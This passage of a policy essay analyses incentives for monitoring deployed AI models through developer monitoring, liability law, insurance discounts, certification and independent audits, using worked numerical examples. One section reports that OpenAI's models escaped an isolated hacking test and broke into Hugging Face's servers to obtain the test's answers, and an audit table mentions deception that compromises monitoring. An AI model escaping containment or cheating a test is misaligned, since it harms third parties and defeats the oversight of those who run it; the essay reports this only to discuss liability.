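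This division of work affects how well the monitoring protects outsiders. Anthropic's system sends its flags directly to the customer, which has a strong reason to act if someone has stolen its login details, but less reason if the flag concerns a profitable product whose users are harming other people. OpenAI at least learns the category and severity of an alert and can restrict the account, but it has to decide whether to do so without seeing the evidence. A customer that appeals can also choose to share only the records that support its case.

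Customers still have to trust the software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observes that a program has to unlock and read the data to scan it, even if no employee can read it. When that comparison appeared in August, neither company had explained how its software would do this, what criteria it would use to identify misuse, or whether a court could demand logs held by the customer. Neither had published an independent audit. The Indian Express added that OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

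Some of the difficulties are technical. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes tools such as remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software a distant computer is running. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because a customer that has checked one version knows little about the next.

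### When customers can go elsewhere

Customers will accept a condition on access only while their alternatives are worse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June, but gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It expected the risk to its business to be greater if competitors did not do the same.

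OpenAI presented itself as the less demanding supplier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies, and The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported a day after the preview that Anthropic would soften its data retention rule. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, since Anthropic had developed its new system with more than 100 customers. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models for internal work without requiring data retention in return.

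The condition costs the developer more if customers who refuse monitoring leave than if they switch to an older model. Suppose the developer earns $80,000 a year from each customer that uses its strongest model and $30,000 from each that uses an older one. If monitoring saves it $100,000 for each customer that accepts, and it loses $50,000 on each that switches to the older model, the condition pays for itself when at least a third of customers accept. If those that refuse leave for a rival instead, the developer loses $80,000 on each, and about 44% have to accept.

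A deployer can avoid developer monitoring by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to download, on its own computers. Its requests then don't pass through the developer's systems, so the developer cannot monitor them or withdraw access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months.

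If that estimate is right, access to a closed model gives a deployer roughly four months of extra progress and saves it the trouble of running a model itself. A security team that faces attackers with the newest tools might value those months highly, while a hospital that drafts appointment reminders might not notice the difference. The lag in a particular field, such as medicine, could also differ from the overall estimate.

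Hosting costs can preserve the developer's advantage even when an open-weight model is nearly as good. Suppose the hospital group values a new open-weight model at $550,000 a year before hosting costs. If hosting costs $150,000, the model is worth $400,000, no more than the group's existing alternative, and access to the closed model is still worth $200,000. If hosting costs only $80,000, access is worth $130,000, and the group refuses the monitoring. The group would also have to replace any safeguards and support that came with the closed model.

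Adverse selection is another problem, because the deployers that leave to avoid monitoring may be the ones that most need it. The developer's safety record would improve as they left, even if they caused the same harm with another model.

Rival developers can strengthen the incentive by asking for similar monitoring. With Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards the same arrangement, in which the customer keeps the data and automated systems look for patterns over time. If both required this monitoring for their strongest models, a bank could not avoid it by switching between them. To avoid it, the bank would have to use an older or open-weight model, or find another developer that asked for less.

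## Legal liability and insurance premiums

Legal liability gives a deployer a reason to prevent harm whichever model it uses. A bank that dislikes one developer's monitoring can switch to another model, but it remains liable for the harm it causes. In the adoption condition, liability raises s, the deployer's share of the harm. The hospital group bears 20% of the harm, and it would break even on the monitoring if courts made it pay for enough of its patients' injuries to raise that share to 50%.

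Suppose that $5 million of the $50 million of harm is the group's own loss, such as repairs and lost business, and that patients suffer the other $45 million. If the group bears 20% of the total, it pays patients $5 million, about 11% of their losses. For the group to bear half, the law would have to make it pay them $20 million, or about 44%. Patients may recover far less than that if they never learn that a message was wrong, can't prove that it injured them, or settle for a small sum.

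### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a company pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Monitoring reduces a deployer's liability under both rules by preventing some incidents. Under negligence, the deployer can also defend itself after an incident by citing its monitoring as evidence of reasonable care.

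The yearly value of the monitoring to the hospital group is

p × (O + u × D) − p × (1 − r) × (O + v × D)

Here O is the group's own loss from an incident, and D is what it pays patients if a court holds it liable. The chance of being held liable is u without monitoring and v with it. As before, p is the chance of an incident without monitoring, and r is the share of that chance that monitoring removes. The table uses p = 2% and O = $5 million, and doubles the payment to patients to D = $10 million.

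| Legal rule | u | v | r | Value of the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | 50% | $150,000 |
| Negligence, where monitoring settles the question of care | 100% | 0% | 50% | $250,000 |
| Negligence, where courts are unsure what care requires | 50% | 30% | 50% | $120,000 |
| Negligence, where courts accept monitoring that doesn't work | 100% | 0% | 0% | $200,000 |

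With a clear standard of care, negligence gives the group a stronger reason to adopt than strict liability does, and the group just breaks even at $250,000. Strict liability would have the same effect only if D were $20 million. But the standard for AI is not clear yet. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks plaintiffs will probably have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is hard to show while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security, but he does not measure that effect.

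The last row shows a weakness of negligence liability. The group would pay up to $200,000 a year for monitoring that prevents nothing, if judges accept it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would pay nothing for such monitoring. Monitoring also creates evidence that can hurt the deployer. If nurses ignored an alert before sending the wrong advice, the log would help the patient's lawyer. If such logs raised v from 30% to 70% in the third row, the value of the monitoring would fall to $80,000.

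If patients recovered everything they lost, strict liability would make the monitoring worth $500,000 to the group, the same as its value to society. The clear negligence rule would make it worth $950,000, so the group might buy monitoring that costs more than the harm it prevents. Courts can avoid this by treating a precaution as reasonable care only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent.

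Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance for US judges replaced strict liability for design defects with a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence. A patient who sues over a model as a defective product may therefore still have to argue about what the developer should have done.

### The 2026 debate over strict liability

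In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done this at work, even if it had hired and supervised the employee carefully. The law does not treat an AI model as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

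OpenAI had a rule against such conduct, had trained its models to follow it and had restricted their internet access. Weil argues that strict liability exists for activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, that stay dangerous despite precautions like these. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what careful training and containment look like, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

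No outside deployer was involved in the Hugging Face attack, but a strict liability rule would also have to specify who pays when one is. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests making the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. If the developer hosted the hospital group's model and patients recovered all their losses, the two companies would together bear the full $50 million. The monitoring would save them a combined $500,000 a year and cost $250,000, so they could agree on a discount that left both better off.

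As Weil describes them, bills in Rhode Island and New York would instead make the developer liable, even if it took care, for model conduct that would be wrongful in a human. This applies if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. Monitoring could help a deployer prove its own care and so shift the whole claim to the developer. This gives the deployer a strong reason to adopt monitoring, but it gives the developer a reason to withhold it, because the developer is left with the claims that careful customers avoid. The developer could charge those customers more to compensate.

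Critics doubt that strict liability is likely, necessary or wise. Calo expects courts to reject it for AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can meet much of the need. However, courts have not yet fully tested how existing law applies to AI, according to McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*.

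Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer of open-source models might decide not to release them if it had to pay for harm it could neither see nor stop.

Liability may lead developers to enter their customers' markets to gain more control. A developer that is liable for a hospital's mistakes but can't see whether nurses read the alerts may prefer to run the message service itself. It could then set the procedures and keep the profit that compensates it for the risk. It would also bear both companies' shares of the harm and wouldn't have to negotiate a fee. But in the earlier example those shares add up to only 40%, which is still too little to justify the monitoring, because outsiders would bear the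 rest.

Developers have other reasons to move into applications. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) says large AI companies are already entering the applications market, and warns that they could degrade or deny service to rivals that depend on their models. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of running a model towards its cost, so developers will look for lasting profits in applications and in services that customers find hard to leave. Strict liability would therefore probably speed up an existing trend, though by how much is unknown. Developers could also protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring customers to indemnify them.

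### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Governments can also require monitoring directly. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and some medical devices. A tool that only drafts appointment reminders would probably not count as high-risk.

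An EU amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Once they apply, a deployer can meet the monitoring duty with its own staff and tools, so the law creates demand for monitoring in general, not specifically for the developer's service.

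In the adoption condition, an expected fine has the same effect as a reward for compliance. A $1.5 million fine would close the hospital group's $150,000 gap by itself if a group without monitoring had a 10% chance of being fined each year. If inspectors visited so rarely that the chance was 1%, the fine would have to be $15 million.

Connecticut's AI law is less demanding. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions but need not audit it for bias or assess its risks. Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that, until 30 September 2027, companies must get a chance to correct violations. A deployer that expects this chance has less reason to comply early.

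### What certification is worth in court

Lawmakers can also offer legal protection to companies that submit to outside checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability the "stick" and immunity in return for audits or disclosure the "carrot". In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could opt in to the standards of a private body licensed by the government. Developers that met the standards would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have wronged) when customers misuse their models. The protection covers only developers, so a deployer that misused a certified model would still be liable.

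An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers much less protection, as does a pilot programme in Connecticut. The table is based on the enacted texts, in Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

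| | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 | State agency to set criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| What the outside body does | Verifies AI models against approved risk standards | Audits AI systems or models |
| Benefit in a private lawsuit | Verification is admissible as evidence in injury and property-damage cases, for the risks it covered | An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
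| Can deployers use it? | Not stated; the benefit is not expressly limited to developers | Yes, since the provision covers lawsuits over "use" as well as development |

Connecticut will approve at most five verification organisations. A company cannot rely on its verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit in private lawsuits if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a required correction.

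A Connecticut deployer that has its own modified model verified could plausibly claim the benefit. A hospital that uses a developer's verified model unchanged has a less certain claim. The law permits the evidence in cases about harm "caused by an artificial intelligence model", without restricting it to the company that obtained the verification. But the exceptions refer to a person "whose" model was verified, and a court may limit the benefit to that person too. Verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change in its deployment context or intended use. A certificate for general office work would therefore be of little help to a hospital that used the model to advise patients about medicines.

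California's wording is better for deployers, because the hospital group could cite an audit in a lawsuit over its use of a model, though only as one piece of evidence. An audit of the finished application would probably help the group more than an audit of the underlying model, which doesn't measure how carefully the nurses checked the model's drafts. A court's trust in either audit may also depend on who chose and paid the auditor.

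For a single deployer, evidence like this may be worth very little. If the hospital group already has the monitoring, and an audit reduces its chance of being held liable after an incident from 30% to 20%, the audit saves it 1% × 10% × $10 million = $10,000 a year. A developer that faced similar claims from incidents at a thousand customers could save $10 million with one audit of its model, so developers are more likely to buy audits. Under strict liability, both would lose most of the saving, because the court would not consider whether the defendant had been careful.

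Neither state requires companies to get certified, but voluntary audits can become expected. BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 could lead people to expect companies to use a state-designated auditor even where other checks suit them better. The enacted law does not establish liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, but a patient's lawyer may still be able to argue that a hospital should have got an audit that its competitors had passed. If judges accept that argument, the law could raise adoption more by exposing companies without an audit to liability than by protecting those with one.

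### How monitoring becomes a premium discount

A liability insurer pays claims in return for a premium. If it charges the same premium whether or not the hospital group monitors its model, the group loses its financial reason to monitor, as it does under a full indemnity. A discount for monitoring can restore that reason. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that premiums tied to safety standards and certification would encourage responsible AI development, and compares them to car insurers' discounts for safe driving.

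To set the discount, the insurer estimates the group's expected claims with and without monitoring. If the policy covers the group's whole $10 million loss, monitoring reduces expected claims from $200,000 a year to $100,000, as in the indemnity example. The insurer must also check that the monitoring is running and that someone answers the alerts. It can then reduce the premium by up to $100,000, plus whatever it saves on handling claims. If it gave a larger discount, it would lose money on the group unless it gained something else, such as a customer likely to stay for years.

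If the group were fully insured, it would need a $250,000 discount to cover the cost of the monitoring, which is more than the $200,000 in expected claims. The insurer doesn't bear the patients' uncompensated losses either, so it has no reason to pay for preventing them. If the law raised the group's share of the harm to 50%, monitoring would reduce expected claims from $500,000 to $250,000. The greater liability would give the insurer a reason to offer a fair discount of $250,000, which would just cover the cost of the monitoring.

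Insurers can help assess monitoring because they see more incidents than any single deployer. For example, an insurer might cover 500 similar hospital groups that use the monitoring and 500 that don't, and expect about 5 incidents a year in the first set and 10 in the second. It could learn within several years whether the monitoring works, while one hospital group might wait 50 years for its first incident. An insurer with only 50 customers would learn almost as slowly as a single hospital group, and if a new model came out every few months, old claims would be a poor guide for both.

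The insurer also loses money if it overestimates how well the monitoring works. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance, since insurers would then stake their own capital on their judgments of risk. The same reasoning applies to insurance for deployers, because an insurer that believes a developer's exaggerated figures pays the resulting claims.

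The second benefit is that insurance can make liability effective when a company couldn't pay a judgment. Suppose the hospital group were legally liable for $25 million of harm but could pay only $15 million before going bankrupt. The monitoring would then save it $150,000 a year instead of $250,000. If the law required $25 million of cover and the insurer priced the policy by risk, a premium discount for monitoring could restore the full $250,000 saving. *Insuring emerging risks* notes that compulsory insurance would also guarantee victims some minimum compensation, as it does for car accidents.

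Weil points out that some losses are too large or too closely linked to insure. One fault in a widely used model could injure patients at hundreds of hospitals on the same day, and premiums from other hospitals would not cover the claims if those hospitals used the same model. Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when conduct creates an uninsurable risk but happens to cause only a small harm. An insurer could also exclude AI claims from its policies. The deployer would then bear the loss and have an incentive to prevent it, but only up to the amount it could pay.

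### Evidence from car insurance

Car insurers have offered discounts for monitoring for years, and their claims data show how customers respond. Jin and Vasserman's working paper *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studies a voluntary programme at a major US insurer, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, along with competitors' prices.

A car insurer let new customers plug a small device into their car that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. Those who joined received an initial discount averaging 4.6%, and the insurer then adjusted their later premiums according to how they had driven. Their renewal discount averaged about 7% and persisted after the device stopped recording, though drivers with bad scores could face a surcharge. Drivers also got immediate feedback, including beeps when the device recorded bad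 driving.

About 10–20% of new customers finished the programme. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which they could see their projected discount and leave without penalty. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have given up $93 to avoid monitoring, because of lost privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the trouble of deciding. The initial discount was worth about $29 on an average six-month premium of $632, so most of the reward had to come from later discounts, which customers could not be sure of earning.

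Jin and Vasserman measured the effect on driving by comparing each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with their claims afterwards. They then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Monitored drivers made 0.009 fewer claims per six months while the device was recording, a reduction of 23%. The average driver was monitored for only 142 days, so the reduction for a full six months of monitoring would have been about 30%.

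During the monitoring period, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims on average than unmonitored drivers with similar recorded characteristics. Changes in how they drove account for 0.009 of this difference, or 64%. The remaining 36% is due to selection, as safer drivers were more likely to join. After monitoring ended, drivers who had completed it made 22% fewer claims than those who had not.

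Jin and Vasserman had no claims data from before customers joined, so they compared claims during monitoring with claims afterwards. If drivers kept some of their better habits after monitoring ended, the study understates the improvement. It also measures the effect only on people who chose to be monitored. Those who declined may have been less able to change how they drove, so a compulsory programme could achieve less.

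NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) estimates that the programme had a modest overall benefit, with customers and insurers together gaining about $13 per driver per year, about two-thirds of it from safer driving. Jin and Vasserman calculate that the insurer could have raised this to about $21 by offering drivers more at sign-up and keeping more of the later savings. If the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors, it would have less reason to pay drivers to join, and fewer would be monitored.

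Zhu (2017) found that drivers became safer after adopting insurance priced on their driving. The sensor data came from people who had adopted such a policy, so it gives little information about how other drivers would respond.

If monitored hospital groups had half as many incidents as the others, an AI insurer might credit the monitoring with the whole difference, even though safer groups may be more likely to accept monitoring. If only 64% of the difference came from the monitoring, as in the car study, it would prevent $64,000 of a group's expected losses a year instead of $100,000. The insurer could still offer a $100,000 discount, because the groups that accepted it really would be cheaper to insure. But the other $36,000 would reward them for already being safer, and the insurer would have to charge its unmonitored customers more to cover it.

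An insurer that bases premiums on monitoring results attracts careful deployers, who expect good scores. The careless deployers that most need monitoring may stay out if they can still afford the premium without it. This is the opposite of the earlier example, in which the riskier hospital group bought the monitoring because it had more harm to prevent.

Car insurers have two advantages over AI insurers. First, they have more data. Drivers in the study made a liability claim about once in ten years on average, so a million customers produce many claims, whereas verifiable cases of harm from AI are still scarce. Second, the discount goes to the driver, whose behaviour the insurer wants to change. At a hospital, the finance department receives the discount while nurses do the extra checking, so the hospital would have to pass on some of the reward, or give the nurses more time, before it could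 expect a similar change in behaviour.

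## Whether an evaluation sold by the developer can be believed

Deployers usually learn from the seller how well a safety service works. A hospital group that pays for an evaluation of its message-drafting application wants to hear about every serious fault, but the developer may prefer a clean result, because a bad one could lose the developer a sale or show that its own model is at fault. A bad result also creates a record that the developer knew of the fault, which an injured patient's lawyer could use to argue negligence if the developer kept selling the model unchanged.

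### The conflict of interest

A conflict of interest can distort an evaluation without anyone lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model early so that its release stays on schedule. A developer can also report accurate results from a test of its best-behaved model, or of one with stricter filters than the customer uses.

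Developers also have reasons to look for faults. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract staff and customers, and that a large incident could damage that reputation. This gives developers a strong reason to find and fix faults before release, but a weaker reason to tell customers about faults that remain.

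An invented example shows how the conflict of interest can make an evaluation less informative for a buyer. One in five applications like the hospital group's has a serious fault. The evaluation detects 80% of these faults and wrongly fails 5% of sound applications. If the developer reports every result, an application that passes still has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If the developer turns half of the failing results into passes, for instance by repeating the test until the application succeeds, that chance rises to 13%. The group then learns little from a pass, since the chance was 20% before the evaluation.

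A fail indicates an 80% chance of a serious fault in both cases, so the group can believe a fail reported by a developer more readily than a pass. But the group can't tell which developers are candid. If half of them are, a pass from an unknown developer leaves a 9% chance of a serious fault, and candid developers get too little credit for their results. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection because less careful companies can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

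### What each kind of evaluator can see

A developer's evaluation may still be better informed than anyone else's. In December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send requests to a model and read its answers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer can also examine the model's internal activity, its training data, and versions of the model without safeguards. It can repeat a test on the day it changes the model, whereas an outside assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

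The developer also sees traffic from many customers, so it can detect misuse spread across several accounts. A single deployer, or an evaluator with one test account, would not notice this misuse. The case for relying on the developer is therefore stronger for misuse monitoring than for evaluations.

Independent evaluators are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. One outside assessment can also save many deployers from repeating the work.

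However, an outside evaluator that needs the developer's permission is only partly independent. Developers take part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues also limit their proposed audits to companies that develop frontier AI, and say that high-risk uses need separate assessments of the deployment.

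### Comparing and changing models

A deployer that relies on its developer's tests will find it hard to compare that developer's model with a rival's, because each developer chooses its own questions, scoring rules and pass mark. If one model scores 96% on its developer's medical safety test and a rival scores 93% on a different developer's test, the deployer may not be able to tell from those scores which model is safer.

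Relying on one supplier's tests also makes it more expensive to switch. If a rival's model would save the hospital group $60,000 a year but require $90,000 of new tests, switching would take 18 months to pay for itself. With portable tests that cost $10,000 to rerun, it would take two months. A developer can also withdraw a testing service, as OpenAI is doing with its Evals platform, so that customers have to move their tests elsewhere.

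The group can protect itself by writing its own test cases and running them on every model it considers, using a portable tool such as Promptfoo. But if a developer trains its model on those cases, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an assessor's tests without consent. They also suggest that assessors add "canary" data, marker text that can later show whether a model was trained on the test. Customers who used OpenAI's free evaluation runs gave up the protection of private tests, because they had to share their evaluations with the company.

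### Evidence from pollution audits and website seals

There is little evidence on how different ways of paying AI assessors would work, but a large experiment has been run in pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit, normally from an auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

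The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

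Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform made such reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

Factories in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

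Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. In a parallel trial, the researchers increased government inspections from roughly two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reported preliminary results that showed no significant fall in pollution. More checking therefore does not guarantee less harm, especially when penalties are slow.

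The experiment is good evidence that the same assessors can behave differently when someone else chooses and pays them, but weaker evidence that a similar reform would make AI safer. A second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chemical at the same outlet, whereas two AI evaluators may disagree because they used different prompts or because the model had changed. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, but a deployer may face no penalty for ignoring a bad evaluation.

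Another problem with voluntary certificates is that applicants select themselves. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman compared websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of this kind, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe awarded its seals without much checking, so a dubious website could easily get one to reassure its visitors.

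This comparison doesn't show that the seal made any website worse, and website privacy is very different from medical advice. But if nearly every AI application passed a developer's evaluation, its certificate might likewise appeal most to deployers that struggled to win trust in other ways. A harder test could have the opposite effect, because unsafe deployers would expect to fail it.

### Separating the assessor from the seller

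Several proposals for AI would bring in outside assessors but let developers choose them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a market of licensed verifiers in which separate organisations build the models, test them and set the standards. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still select and pay the verifier, in Connecticut's pilot and under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. A verifier that failed too many models could then lose its clients to a more lenient competitor, much as a strict auditor could in Gujarat.

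Pooled funding would remove the direct payment from developer to assessor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that a top company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company could threaten to leave after a bad result. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

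Deployers could also pool their money. If 1,000 hospital groups split the cost of a $600,000 assessment of a model they all used, each would pay $600. But each would prefer to read the results for free while the others paid, so the plan would need a compulsory fee or an organisation that shared its findings only with members.

A public body could assign assessors from an approved list, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would stop developers from choosing lenient assessors, though the body would have to match assessors' skills to the product. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. Partnership on AI suggests that the bodies overseeing assessors keep public registers of members and publish disciplinary outcomes.

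Rechecks deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. If an assessor can earn $50,000 of future business by passing a faulty model, and a second team rechecks 20% of assessments and always spots a false pass, the penalty must be at least $250,000. If the second team spots only half of the false passes, the minimum rises to $500,000. Losing its licence might cost an established assessor that much, but it would not deter one about to leave the business.

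An evaluation is easier to recheck when its methods are published. An assessor can publish the model version, settings, scoring rules and pass mark while keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. If it also registers its criteria before the test, it can't choose criteria afterwards to suit the results. The test reports that Microsoft requires for its copyright indemnity are much less open.

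### Assurance levels

Buyers also need to know how thorough an assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor is in its conclusions about a developer. A high level doesn't mean the developer is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that the developer's safeguards are poor. The cost estimates in the table are rough.

| Level | Typical duration | Main evidence | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
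|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the API, some internal information and the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
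| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

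Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor only from level 3. At the first two levels the developer can still pay, which is the financial tie that the Gujarat reform removed, although level 2 requires auditors not to rely on a single client for their revenue. A hospital group that reads a favourable level 1 report should also know that the auditor took much of the developer's information on trust.

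The levels would be more useful to deployers if the results expired. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to be downgraded or reviewed when the model, its safeguards or its deployment changes materially. Otherwise, a deployer could keep citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

Some supporters of these audits have a financial interest in them. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes frontier AI auditing, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders. Two of the paper's co-authors work for that company, which has proposed an underwriting standard that takes audits into account. The cost estimates and claimed benefits would be more convincing coming from someone with less at stake, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

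### Paying assessors who find nothing

Assessors also need a reason to invest in good tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying them for each unsafe company they catch can fail. In its model, AI companies must use private regulators, and each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. The companies see this decision before they choose whether to develop AI safely. Good tools cost a regulator 1 unit of profit per company and, in the main example, catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator without them catches none.

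Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, and good tools cost a regulator 1. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator has good tools, so the regulator earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators learn not to invest in the tools, and companies go back to taking risks.

Bova and colleagues' alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. A regulator with good tools deters its companies from taking risks, keeps the payment and makes 0.2 after costs. A regulator without good tools misses the companies that take risks and loses the payment.

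| Payment scheme | Regulator's profit with good tools | Regulator's profit without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 per unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment of 1.2, forfeited after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The smallest forfeitable payment that works is given by

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here g is the payment, r_l and r_h are the regulator's profits before payment without and with good tools, and p_l is the chance that a regulator without good tools catches an unsafe company. p_l is squared because companies compete in pairs and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both. In the main example p_l is zero, so g must exceed 1. If p_l were 50%, g would have to exceed 1.33, because regulators without good tools would sometimes keep the payment by luck.

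If the payment is too generous, regulators may invest in good tools even where the risks are low, and slow down companies whose shortcuts would have benefited society. In the simulations, even a well-designed payment does not keep all regulators vigilant, because some become complacent once their companies behave safely.

These theoretical results assume that the government always discovers a miss. If it discovered only one in ten, a regulator without good tools would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and g would have to exceed 10 instead of 1. Serious AI incidents are too rare to expose most misses, so the government would need to do its own rechecks. In the Gujarat reform, auditors received their fee whether or not a factory was over the limit, and in the second year they earned less if rechecks contradicted them.

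### Cost, confidentiality and scarce assessors

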